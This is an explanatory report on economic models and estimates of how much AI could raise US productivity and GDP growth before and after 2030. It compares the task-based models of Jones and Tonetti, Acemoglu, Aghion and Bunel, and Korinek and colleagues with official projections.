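A data centre counts in GDP as soon as it is built, even if nobody ever makes good use of it, but only the part made in the country counts. Computing equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, and the United States imports much of it. If a $10 billion data centre contains $7.5 billion of imported equipment, building it directly adds only $2.5 billion to US GDP. This is why, in Furman's simulation, the data-centre buildout by itself has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%.

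Spending also has to keep rising to add to growth. If a country builds $800 billion worth of data centres one year and the same amount the next, construction contributes nothing to growth in the second year. Any further growth has to come from what people do with the computers.

Spending figures can also understate how fast AI is improving. Allowing for better models and cheaper use, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year, many times faster than spending on computing. The newsletter Import AI quotes their warning that conventional statistics show a sector growing slowly while its underlying capacity more than doubles each year. But a twentyfold increase in AI output isn't worth twenty times as much to users, because some of it replaces work that was already cheap and some goes into answers nobody needed.

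Data centres count as an input in TFP, the usual measure of technological progress. Suppose new data centres make a country's capital grow by 3% a year instead of 2%. If capital has a weight of one third, this accounts for an extra 0.33 percentage points of output growth. If output growth rises by exactly that much, TFP growth stays the same. If output growth rises by less, for example because half of the chips are waiting for power, measured TFP growth falls.

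## How the tasks AI cannot do limit growth

Most products need many tasks, and doing one better rarely makes up for failing at another. A data centre without power produces nothing, however good its chips are. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that, like the seal, can make the whole fail. How far they limit growth depends on how well other tasks can replace them and on their share of the economy.

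### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is 1, each task's share of spending stays the same. If σ is below 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, because firms have little use for more of it without more of the other tasks.

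The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Divide all tasks into those that AI takes over and those that it doesn't. Call their outputs M and H, and measure each so that it equals 1 today. If the tasks AI takes over now account for a share s of all costs, total output Y is given by

1/Y = s/M + (1 − s)/H

Suppose AI can do its tasks in unlimited amounts. Then s/M shrinks to zero while H stays at 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Benjamin Jones's formula for research gives the same result when AI works infinitely fast. For other values of σ below 1, the same steps give a gain of

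(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that AI takes over | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only 2% richer. Unlimited output of half of all tasks would double total output, and unlimited output of 90% would raise it tenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes as the share of tasks nears 100%. Going from 80% to 90% doubles total output, as the first 50% did, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it again.

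In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, makes up a third of GDP. Under these assumptions, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than 20%.

Jones and Tonetti base their case for a low σ partly on computers. Firms have far more computing power than in 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

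The 2% figure for software covers only what the economy spends on software now. Cheap software could also take over accounting or logistics work that people do today, and s would then be much larger than 2%.

The formula also assumes that the people and equipment AI replaces don't move to other work. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, H would rise and the gain would become (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, automating half of all tasks would raise output fourfold, and automating 90% would raise it 100-fold. These match the gains calculated by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu in the examples above. So the ability of displaced workers to change jobs can matter as much as σ. Few programmers could retrain as nurses or electricians within three years, so the original formula's smaller gains are a better guide to 2030.

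### What past automation contributed

To measure how much automation has added to growth, Jones and Tonetti divide each industry's work into tasks that either people or machines can do. Firms switch a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply. Productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons, such as better products.

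No official statistics record which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, firms automated about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs.

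Their main equation is then

TFP growth = baseline improvement + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people's own improvement with the "other reasons". In private business it was at most −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, and capital earned 35% of income. For the equation to hold, machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In every industry the gap was at least 3 points:

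| Sector and period | TFP growth a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

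The last column shows what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in the first year while machines kept improving at their old ones. Growth in private business would nearly have stopped, because the machines' tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would have added little. Most past growth came from giving machines new tasks. If AI follows the same pattern, a model that gets better at programming will add less to growth than one that can also run a warehouse.

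These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If firms automated at half the rate it estimated, the machines' lead in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The March 2026 version of the paper is marked preliminary, and its numbers have changed since February. The abstract quoted that month in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave the lead as at least 5 points, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, put automation's share of past growth at around half.

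### How fast growth rises in the simulations

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which firms also automate research. Automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If this continues at its past pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth is slightly higher but still doesn't reach 3% until late in the century.

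In the fastest case, all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His May slides show growth of 4.7% a year in 2020, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. By 2030 income per person is 1.5 times what the old 2% trend would have given, and by 2040 it is 3.2 times. In the March paper, this case leads to infinite income around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

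The fastest case starts in 2020 with more than twice the usual US growth rate, so it is not a forecast for 2030. If the same path began in 2027, growth would be a little over 5% at the end of 2029 and would not reach 7.3% until 2037.

As with the loop in AI research, growth keeps accelerating if the overall strength of the feedback is above 1. In the March paper, it is 2.06 in the fastest case and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, with population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually approach 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. At 0.90, it would approach only 9%. This sensitivity makes the model a poor guide to the distant future, but in the slow case growth changes so gradually that the coming decades are hardly affected. Even requiring people to do 3% of tasks forever makes no visible difference for 75 years.

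### Could automation come much sooner?

AI company executives often expect AI to have large effects within years, but in an earlier version of the simulation it raised output by only 4% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of this gap to how seriously economists take weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be needed for decades to calm a dementia patient through a confused night, rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten class. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model but predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth depends on, and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. Once no essential task needs a person, human labour is no longer a weak link, whatever the value of σ.

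In the formula, growth depends heavily on how fast AI takes over work. If AI took over all cognitive work within three years and did it in unlimited amounts, output would grow by about 14% a year at σ = 0.5, or 6% at σ = 0.3. The tasks AI cannot do therefore do not rule out a few years of double-digit growth. In one scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15% a year if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

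Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports even stronger effects from a model called GATE. Growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% at 50% to 70% automation. Growth this fast is possible if displaced workers can move freely to other tasks. In that case, with σ = 0.5, automating 30% of tasks doubles output, which is growth of 19% a year if it happens over four years.

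But if cognitive tasks are half of what people still do, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks about 14 times as fast as machines have since 1950, and more than five times as fast as in the computer industry. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030, which would be too late to raise growth before then.

Another reply is that firms can eliminate slow tasks without automating them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks is fixed, and firms can only find new ways to do them. Real firms also redesign their work so that they no longer need some tasks. Online banking replaced many visits to a branch, although no machine could do everything a cashier does.

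In the formula, eliminating a task raises output as much as having machines do it for free. The gain from dropping slow tasks also grows as automation spreads. At σ = 0.5, dropping tasks that make up 5% of today's costs would raise output by about 5% now. If AI already did 90% of tasks, dropping the same 5% would double output. Firms would then have a strong incentive to find ways around the tasks that still needed people.

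However, firms were already redesigning their work during the decades that Jones and Tonetti studied, and still automated only 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. To bring rapid growth before 2030, they would have to automate tasks many times faster. Jobs also tend to contain more tasks than outsiders expect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better than they could. As Jones notes, there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their work.

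### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI to keep becoming much more capable. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet that growth will not reach 15% in any year through 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

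Growth of 16.6% a year, they point out, would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
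5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

A short burst of growth would not require every assumption on the list. Machines that yielded twice their cost each year would bring 45% growth without any new technology, so the fifth assumption isn't always necessary. If Korinek and colleagues are right that growth could reach 15% with people still doing half of today's cognitive work, automation doesn't have to reach the whole economy either. Double-digit growth lasting many years would require most of the assumptions.

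The third assumption concerns an old worry about demand. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy built on mass production must decline once machines take most jobs, because the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. The best answer is that somebody earns the income from everything the economy sells. If wages fall, profits rise, and the owners can spend or invest them. Governments can also tax profits and give the money to people who have lost their jobs. But owners may save much of their extra income, and firms won't build factories if they doubt that anyone will buy the products. A shortage of demand could therefore slow growth for some years if governments reacted late.

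Weak links make cyber incidents worse, because one broken link can stop everything that depends on it. Jones gives the example of a criminal using AI to hack the financial system. Still, an attack would have to be enormous to cancel rapid growth. Stopping the entire economy for one day costs about 0.3% of a year's output, so a complete stop would have to last about five weeks to cancel ten percentage points of growth. Repeated smaller attacks might do more damage by making firms and governments afraid to use AI.

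### What people would spend their money on

When something gets very cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on other things. GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so the fastest-growing products count for less and less. Growth could stay high if people instead bought more and more of whatever AI produced.

Suppose AI makes half of the economy grow by 30% a year, while the other half, which depends on people, grows by 1%. If consumers replace one kind of product with the other at σ = 0.5, growth fades as follows:

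| Years since the start | Share of spending on AI-made products | GDP growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 32% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 22% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 7% | 3.2% |

The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet, which still needs as many players as in Beethoven's time. Aghion and colleagues show that the effect can keep growth steady even when machines do almost everything. But it works gradually. In the example above, growth is still above 10% after three years, so changes in spending would not prevent a boom before 2030 if AI had already transformed half of the economy.

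The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that AI will transform much less than half of the economy. It expects little effect on productivity in care, construction, hospitality or personal services. Even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up roughly 20% of the US and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. If the elasticity of substitution between sectors' output (σ) were 0.5 and nobody changed jobs, the gain would be 11%. AI could also increase the need for care if it helped people live longer without doing much against dementia.

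Moll and Imas mention "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them. Some parents would want a human teacher for their child even if a machine taught better. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who make this objection may not take seriously how good AI could become. Their reply is fair for tax advice or a medical scan, where most people care mainly about the result, but less convincing for childcare or live music, where human company is part of what people pay for.

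### Scarce materials

Growth also needs land, metals and energy. The Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. The formula gives a similar limit if natural resources earn 5% of income, their supply is fixed and σ = 0.5. Unlimited amounts of everything else would then raise output at most 20-fold. Better technology could raise that limit by reducing the material needed or providing substitutes.

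A limit of 20 or 30 times today's output would not affect growth before 2030, since three years of 30% growth would only slightly more than double output. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online essay based on US data about what each industry buys from the others, a fully automated economy using present production methods could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce itself.

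That estimate assumes full automation, and readers disputed whether chip factories could keep up. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chips might limit growth only after the fourth doubling. For the rest of the 2020s, data centres' existing shortages of power and memory matter more than the world's supply of metals.

### Laws and licences

Rules can require people to do a task even after AI is able to do it. More than a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence or certification. A doctor usually has to sign a prescription, and a licensed engineer has to approve the plans for a bridge. If AI did nine tenths of the engineer's work, and the remaining tenth was a review that took as long as before, each engineer could handle at most ten times as many bridges.

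Governments can relax such rules quickly when they want to. In the spring of 2020, US regulators took only weeks to allow far more medical appointments by video. Much office work, including most programming and marketing, needs no licence. Regulation is therefore unlikely to stop AI from spreading through offices before 2030, though it could delay large gains in health care, transport and construction. Accidents could also lead to stricter rules.

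Technical problems and slow approval have both delayed driverless cars. In 2005 several completed a desert race organised by DARPA, a US military research agency, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. A car that drives well on most roads must also handle rare situations, and regulators and insurers want evidence that it can.

### The time firms need to reorganise

Electricity is the standard example of how slowly firms can change. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920. Its largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to appear.

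Factory design explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners placed the machines where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory to suit the work, which often meant constructing a new building.

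Computers followed a similar course. Intel released the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but personal computer sales were only about 20 million in 1990. Home computers and electric lighting each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Offices that replaced typewriters with word processors but kept their old procedures gained less than those that changed how they worked.

AI has an advantage over both, because firms can use it on computers and networks they already own. A company can give its entire staff access in a day. But it still has to decide who checks the results, who is responsible for mistakes and which jobs to change. It also has to connect AI to its records, which may be spread across many old systems. AI can help with some of this, for example by rewriting old software, but managers and staff have to agree on the new arrangements.

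If the largest gains from AI came four times as fast as those from electricity, they would take 10 years and arrive in late 2032, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. To arrive by the end of 2029, they would have to come almost six times as fast as those from electricity. New firms could shorten the wait by organising their work around AI from the start, but they would have to take customers from older firms. In hospitals, construction or manufacturing, they would also need buildings, equipment and permits before they could grow.

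## Why standard economic estimates are small

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth use a much simpler method than the models described so far. Economists estimate what share of the economy's work AI will affect and how much it will cut the cost of that work, then multiply the two. The result is usually less than one percentage point of extra growth a year.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the result behind this method in 1978. In its simplest form, it is

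gain in TFP = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper. Firms can then produce as much as before with 0.2% fewer resources and use the freed resources to produce more, so TFP rises by 0.2%. They may also change how they work, for example by keeping more detailed accounts. When the price drop is small, these changes add almost nothing to TFP, because firms were already buying about as much bookkeeping as was worth the price.

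The theorem is exact only for tiny improvements in an economy with competitive markets. Large improvements change each task's share of total cost. If half of all tasks became ten times as cheap, a calculation with fixed shares would show output rising 3.2-fold. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, output would rise only 2.3-fold, because the cheaper tasks would make up a shrinking share of total cost. The theorem therefore overstates large gains when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

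This error has little effect on the most cautious estimates, which assume that AI makes about 5% of the economy's work a seventh cheaper. Those estimates are small because of the numbers economists put into the formula, not because of weak links.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known estimate by splitting each of the two terms into two parts:

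TFP gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

He took the values from other researchers' work:

- **Exposure, 20%.** In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated how much of each task in the US economy language models could do. Acemoglu counted the tasks that AI could do almost entirely, weighted by their value.
- **Worth automating within ten years, 23%.** Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images. At current costs, US firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do.
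- **Labour cost saved, 27%.** This is the average of a 40% gain in an experiment on professional writing and a 14% gain in customer service.
- **Labour's share of costs, 53.5%.** AI saves working time but not the cost of the office or the equipment.

The first two numbers give 4.6% of the economy, and the other two give a saving of 14.4%. Multiplying these gives a 0.66% increase in TFP over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. In an economy the size of the United States, the full increase would be worth about $220 billion a year at the end of the ten years. An April 2024 draft gave 0.71%, using the same calculation with a labour share of 57%.

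Acemoglu suspects that even this estimate is too high. The experiments measured tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and AI may save less on the many tasks that depend on context and lack such a measure. Allowing for this lowered the draft's estimate to under 0.55%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The post describes 0.71 percentage points as plausible for a single year, which is ten times the draft's figure.

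The formula is much more sensitive to how much work AI takes over than to how well AI does it. If AI made labour free in all the tasks that Acemoglu expects firms to automate, TFP would rise by only 2.5% over the decade.

The 20% for exposure is disputed. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, traces it to a misreading of the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories. In the middle category, AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, and they gave it a score of 0.5 for convenience. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean AI could do exactly half the work, so he left out the whole category because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half.

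Arnon includes the middle category, gives slightly more weight to the one above it, and finds that 40% of the economy's work is exposed. That change alone would double the ten-year gain to 1.3%.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get ten times as much. The last column of the table shows how the result grows as each of their inputs in turn replaces Acemoglu's:

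| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Worth automating | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The final result is about 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. The largest change, to the exposure estimate, is also the least well supported. The 60% figure comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues that rated the abilities each job needs, not its tasks. A job can need many abilities that AI has and still consist mostly of work that AI cannot do. Aghion and Bunel also acknowledge that the 60% is not a share of GDP, though they expect the GDP share to be similar.

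Their second change is much more convincing. The 23% figure holds at current costs, so applying it to the next ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If costs fall by 22% a year, in line with past declines in the cost of computing, about half of exposed tasks become worth automating within a decade. If costs halve every year, about 80% do.

The estimates of labour cost savings differ because they use different experimental results. Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrowly defined. Aghion and Bunel also use the customer-service gain of about 25% measured after staff had used the tool for some months, instead of the 14% gain from the first month.

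Accepting only Arnon's figure for exposure and the 50% for tasks worth automating gives 2.9% over ten years, or about 0.3 points a year. Any such estimate is very uncertain. Combining the lowest values Aghion and Bunel found in the literature gives 0.07 points a year, and combining the highest gives 1.24.

They also make an estimate without the formula. Annual growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points when computers and the internet spread in the United States after 1995. If AI has a similar effect, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual growth. But this assumes that AI will be about as important as electricity or computers, which is the question an estimate should help answer.

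### Official projections

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a more detailed version of the formula that follows savings from one industry to the next. In its 2024 study, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth over ten years. A 2025 study of the G7 economies estimates the gain in output per worker at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the most exposed countries, including the United States and Britain.

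In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term. It treated this as possible extra growth beyond its main forecast.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects generative AI to support growth in 2027 and 2028, but it expects other forces, including lower immigration, to offset the gain. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, CBO expects AI to raise total factor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, including the effect of AI.

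Arnon adds a timetable for adoption to Acemoglu's formula. About 40% to 50% of workers used earlier technologies such as the personal computer within ten years of their introduction, and AI adoption has started somewhat faster. Arnon therefore projects that AI's contribution to TFP growth will rise from 0.09 percentage points in 2027 to 0.18 in 2030 and peak at about 0.2 in 2032.

| Estimate | Period | Measure | AI's contribution, points a year | Main assumption |
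|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years | TFP | 0.07 | Firms use AI for under 5% of the economy's work |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years | TFP | 0.68 | Firms use AI for 30% of the economy's work |
| OECD, 2024 | Ten years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 | Adoption is gradual and gains spread between industries |
| OECD, 2025 | Ten years | Output per worker | 0.4–1.3 in the most exposed countries | Gains depend on the speed of adoption and the mix of industries |
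| IMF, 2026 | Medium term | World GDP | 0.1–0.8 | Gains depend on the speed of adoption and countries' readiness |
| CBO | 2026–2036 | TFP | 0.1 | Firms invest more in AI and use it more |
| Arnon | 2025–2035 | TFP | 0.01 rising to 0.2 | AI spreads somewhat faster than earlier digital technologies |

From the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, these rates would raise TFP by only about 0.2% on Acemoglu's figures, 0.3% on the Congressional Budget Office's and 0.4% on Arnon's. Even Aghion and Bunel's estimate gives only 2%.

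Official projections can also be small even if there is a real chance of a boom, because CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and a 10% chance that it adds five. The middle outcome is 0.1, although the average is about 0.6.

### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of Acemoglu's paper, examines the four ways AI can raise productivity in his framework. AI can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, make machines better at tasks they already do, and create new tasks. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% covers only the first two.

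The formula uses one cost saving for the whole decade, so it doesn't account for AI improving during that time. One practical reason is that economists can run experiments only with existing tools. Acemoglu also expects little gain from better machines in tasks that are already automated, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over.

But AI can also improve at the tasks it takes over in the coming years, as machines did in Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation. Arnon allows for some improvement by assuming that labour cost savings rise from 25% to 40%, but only over several decades.

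**New tasks and products.** The cost share of a product that doesn't exist yet can't be measured. Arnon leaves out new products and changes in quality, though AI could lower quality as well as raise it. Acemoglu adds that some new tasks may be harmful. For example, better tools for manipulating people online could raise GDP without making anyone better off.

Leaving out new kinds of work would have been a serious omission in the past. The economist David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940, so a formula based on the tasks of 1940 would have missed most of the work done in 2018. But that change took 78 years, and new occupations are unlikely to make up much of the economy by 2030.

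Aghion and Bunel leave the effect of AI doing research out of their estimate because its size and timing are so uncertain. They therefore consider the estimate a lower bound in this respect. Their example of such research is GNoME, an AI system that suggested large numbers of possible new materials, which researchers must still test in the laboratory.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with earlier inventions to explain why research matters so much. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The microscope had a longer-lasting effect because it helped people make further discoveries.

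The ideas production function gives a rough estimate of the size of this omission. Suppose AI raised research effort by 10% in every field at the start of 2027, with λ = 1 and β = 3 as before. Technology would be about 0.4% higher by the end of 2029 than without AI, as much as Arnon expects from all other uses of AI in those years. If AI doubled research effort, the gain would be 3.6%. Since firms rarely use discoveries immediately, much of the gain would come after 2030.

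A gain in TFP also leads firms to invest more, which the formula leaves out. At capital's present share of income, output eventually gains about 1.5 times as much as TFP, so a 0.66% gain in TFP would raise output by about 1%. Acemoglu's estimates of the GDP gain are between about 1% and 1.5%. In the OECD's 2024 estimates, output per worker also gains about 1.5 times as much as TFP.

Economists who expect very fast growth reply that full automation would make this multiplier far larger, as in Trammell and Korinek's example. But while people still do most physical work, the ordinary multiplier is a better guide.

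Some omissions could make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel point out that productivity growth in rich countries fell sharply after the early 2000s, even as smartphones and social networks spread. One explanation is that a few large technology companies grew dominant enough to discourage new competitors. The same companies already control much of the data and computing power behind AI, so they could hold back competition in AI from the start.

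### Inputs that are out of date

The 23% figure for tasks worth automating is the most clearly outdated input. Svanberg and colleagues studied vision systems that firms have to build or adapt for particular tasks, but an office can now subscribe to a general AI model.

AI has also become cheaper much faster than Aghion and Bunel assumed. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of AI output and spending on computing imply that the cost of a given amount of output fell by a factor of almost nine each year in 2024 and 2025. But the price of AI is only part of what firms pay to automate a task.

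The 27% estimate for labour cost savings comes from studies of tools that are now several generations old. The writing experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, and the customer-service study used an even older tool. Scientists' answers in OpenAI's 2026 survey imply that ChatGPT saved about half the labour on research tasks and two thirds on programming, though these are only their own impressions. The 27% estimate is probably too low for desk work, but the survey doesn't show by how much.

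The 2023 ratings of jobs' exposure to AI are too low for some jobs but still reasonable for others. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks before AI agents could work on their own for hours, as OpenAI's agents now do in some of its research. Exposure has changed much less for physical work. Arnon estimates that AI could do 75.5% of the tasks in office support, but only 14.4% in factory production and 8.9% in construction. Better language models alone would hardly raise the figures for factory production and construction.

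No comparable evidence has replaced the figure for labour's share of costs. That figure depends on how industries divide their spending between workers and equipment, not on what a particular AI model can do.

The formula gives a TFP gain of 11.4% if 50% of the economy is exposed to AI, 80% of that work is worth automating, automation saves half the labour cost, and the labour share is 57%. Spread over ten years, this gain would add about 1.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Over four years, it would add 2.7 points a year, temporarily tripling TFP growth from 1.3% to 4%. This would require firms to use AI in 40% of the economy's work within four years.

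Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario uses similar inputs. It implies 2.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year up to 2030, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool that lets readers change the inputs.

### Why the formula cannot show an acceleration

The formula gives one total gain, even with very high inputs. The economist chooses how good AI will be and how widely firms will use it, and the result does not affect either input. The formula therefore leaves out the possibility that higher output pays for more chips or that better AI designs its successor. Dividing the total gain by ten years gives the same extra growth every year.

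Including a timetable for adoption changes how the estimated gains vary over time but adds no feedback. In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution rises until 2032 and then falls to about 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s, as firms run out of profitable new uses. A lasting gain of just under 0.04 points remains, because industries that use a lot of AI tend to have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy.

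The small estimates are therefore not evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, because the formula excludes it by assumption. The formula can still be accurate for a few years if the feedback is weak or slow. Suppose AI adds 0.1 points to growth in 2026 and its contribution doubles every year. From 2027 through 2029, AI would raise output by about 1.4%, compared with 0.3% if its contribution stayed at 0.1 points a year. A forecast based on the constant rate would therefore be too low by only about 1% of GDP at the end of 2029. If the doubling continued, AI would add 12.8 points to growth in 2033.

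## Scenario models of the economy to 2030

Scenario models assume a path for AI and calculate what the economy would look like each year along it. Unlike the ten-year estimates, they can show growth speeding up, because AI takes over more work each year and investment responds. They are useful when nobody can say which path is likely. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes an earlier example in which Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared automation at its past pace with the arrival of transformative AI in 5 or 20 years.

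Korinek's newer model, built with Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, stops at the start of 2030. The AI developer Anthropic, where Korinek and McCrory work as economists, published it in September 2026 through its Anthropic Institute. Korinek and colleagues call the results scenarios, not predictions, and give no probabilities for them.

### From tasks to output

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as one review. AI may handle some reviews while people do the rest. The model applies AI only to cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. It leaves out advances in robotics.

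To a first approximation, AI's effect on TFP is

TFP gain = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × adoption × gain per task

This is close to Acemoglu's formula, but here the last three terms grow over time. In the middle scenario they reach 30%, 40% and 0.45 by 2030. The 0.45 is a logarithm and means AI makes the work 57% more productive. With labour earning 60% of income, TFP rises by about 3%.

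GDP rises by much more than that because of investment. A firm still pays mainly for labour when AI assists a worker, but it pays for computers instead when AI does the task alone, so demand for capital rises. In the middle scenario, the capital stock is 14% larger than it would be without AI, which adds about five percentage points to output. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, leaving GDP 8.3% higher.

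| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption within those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that uses AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
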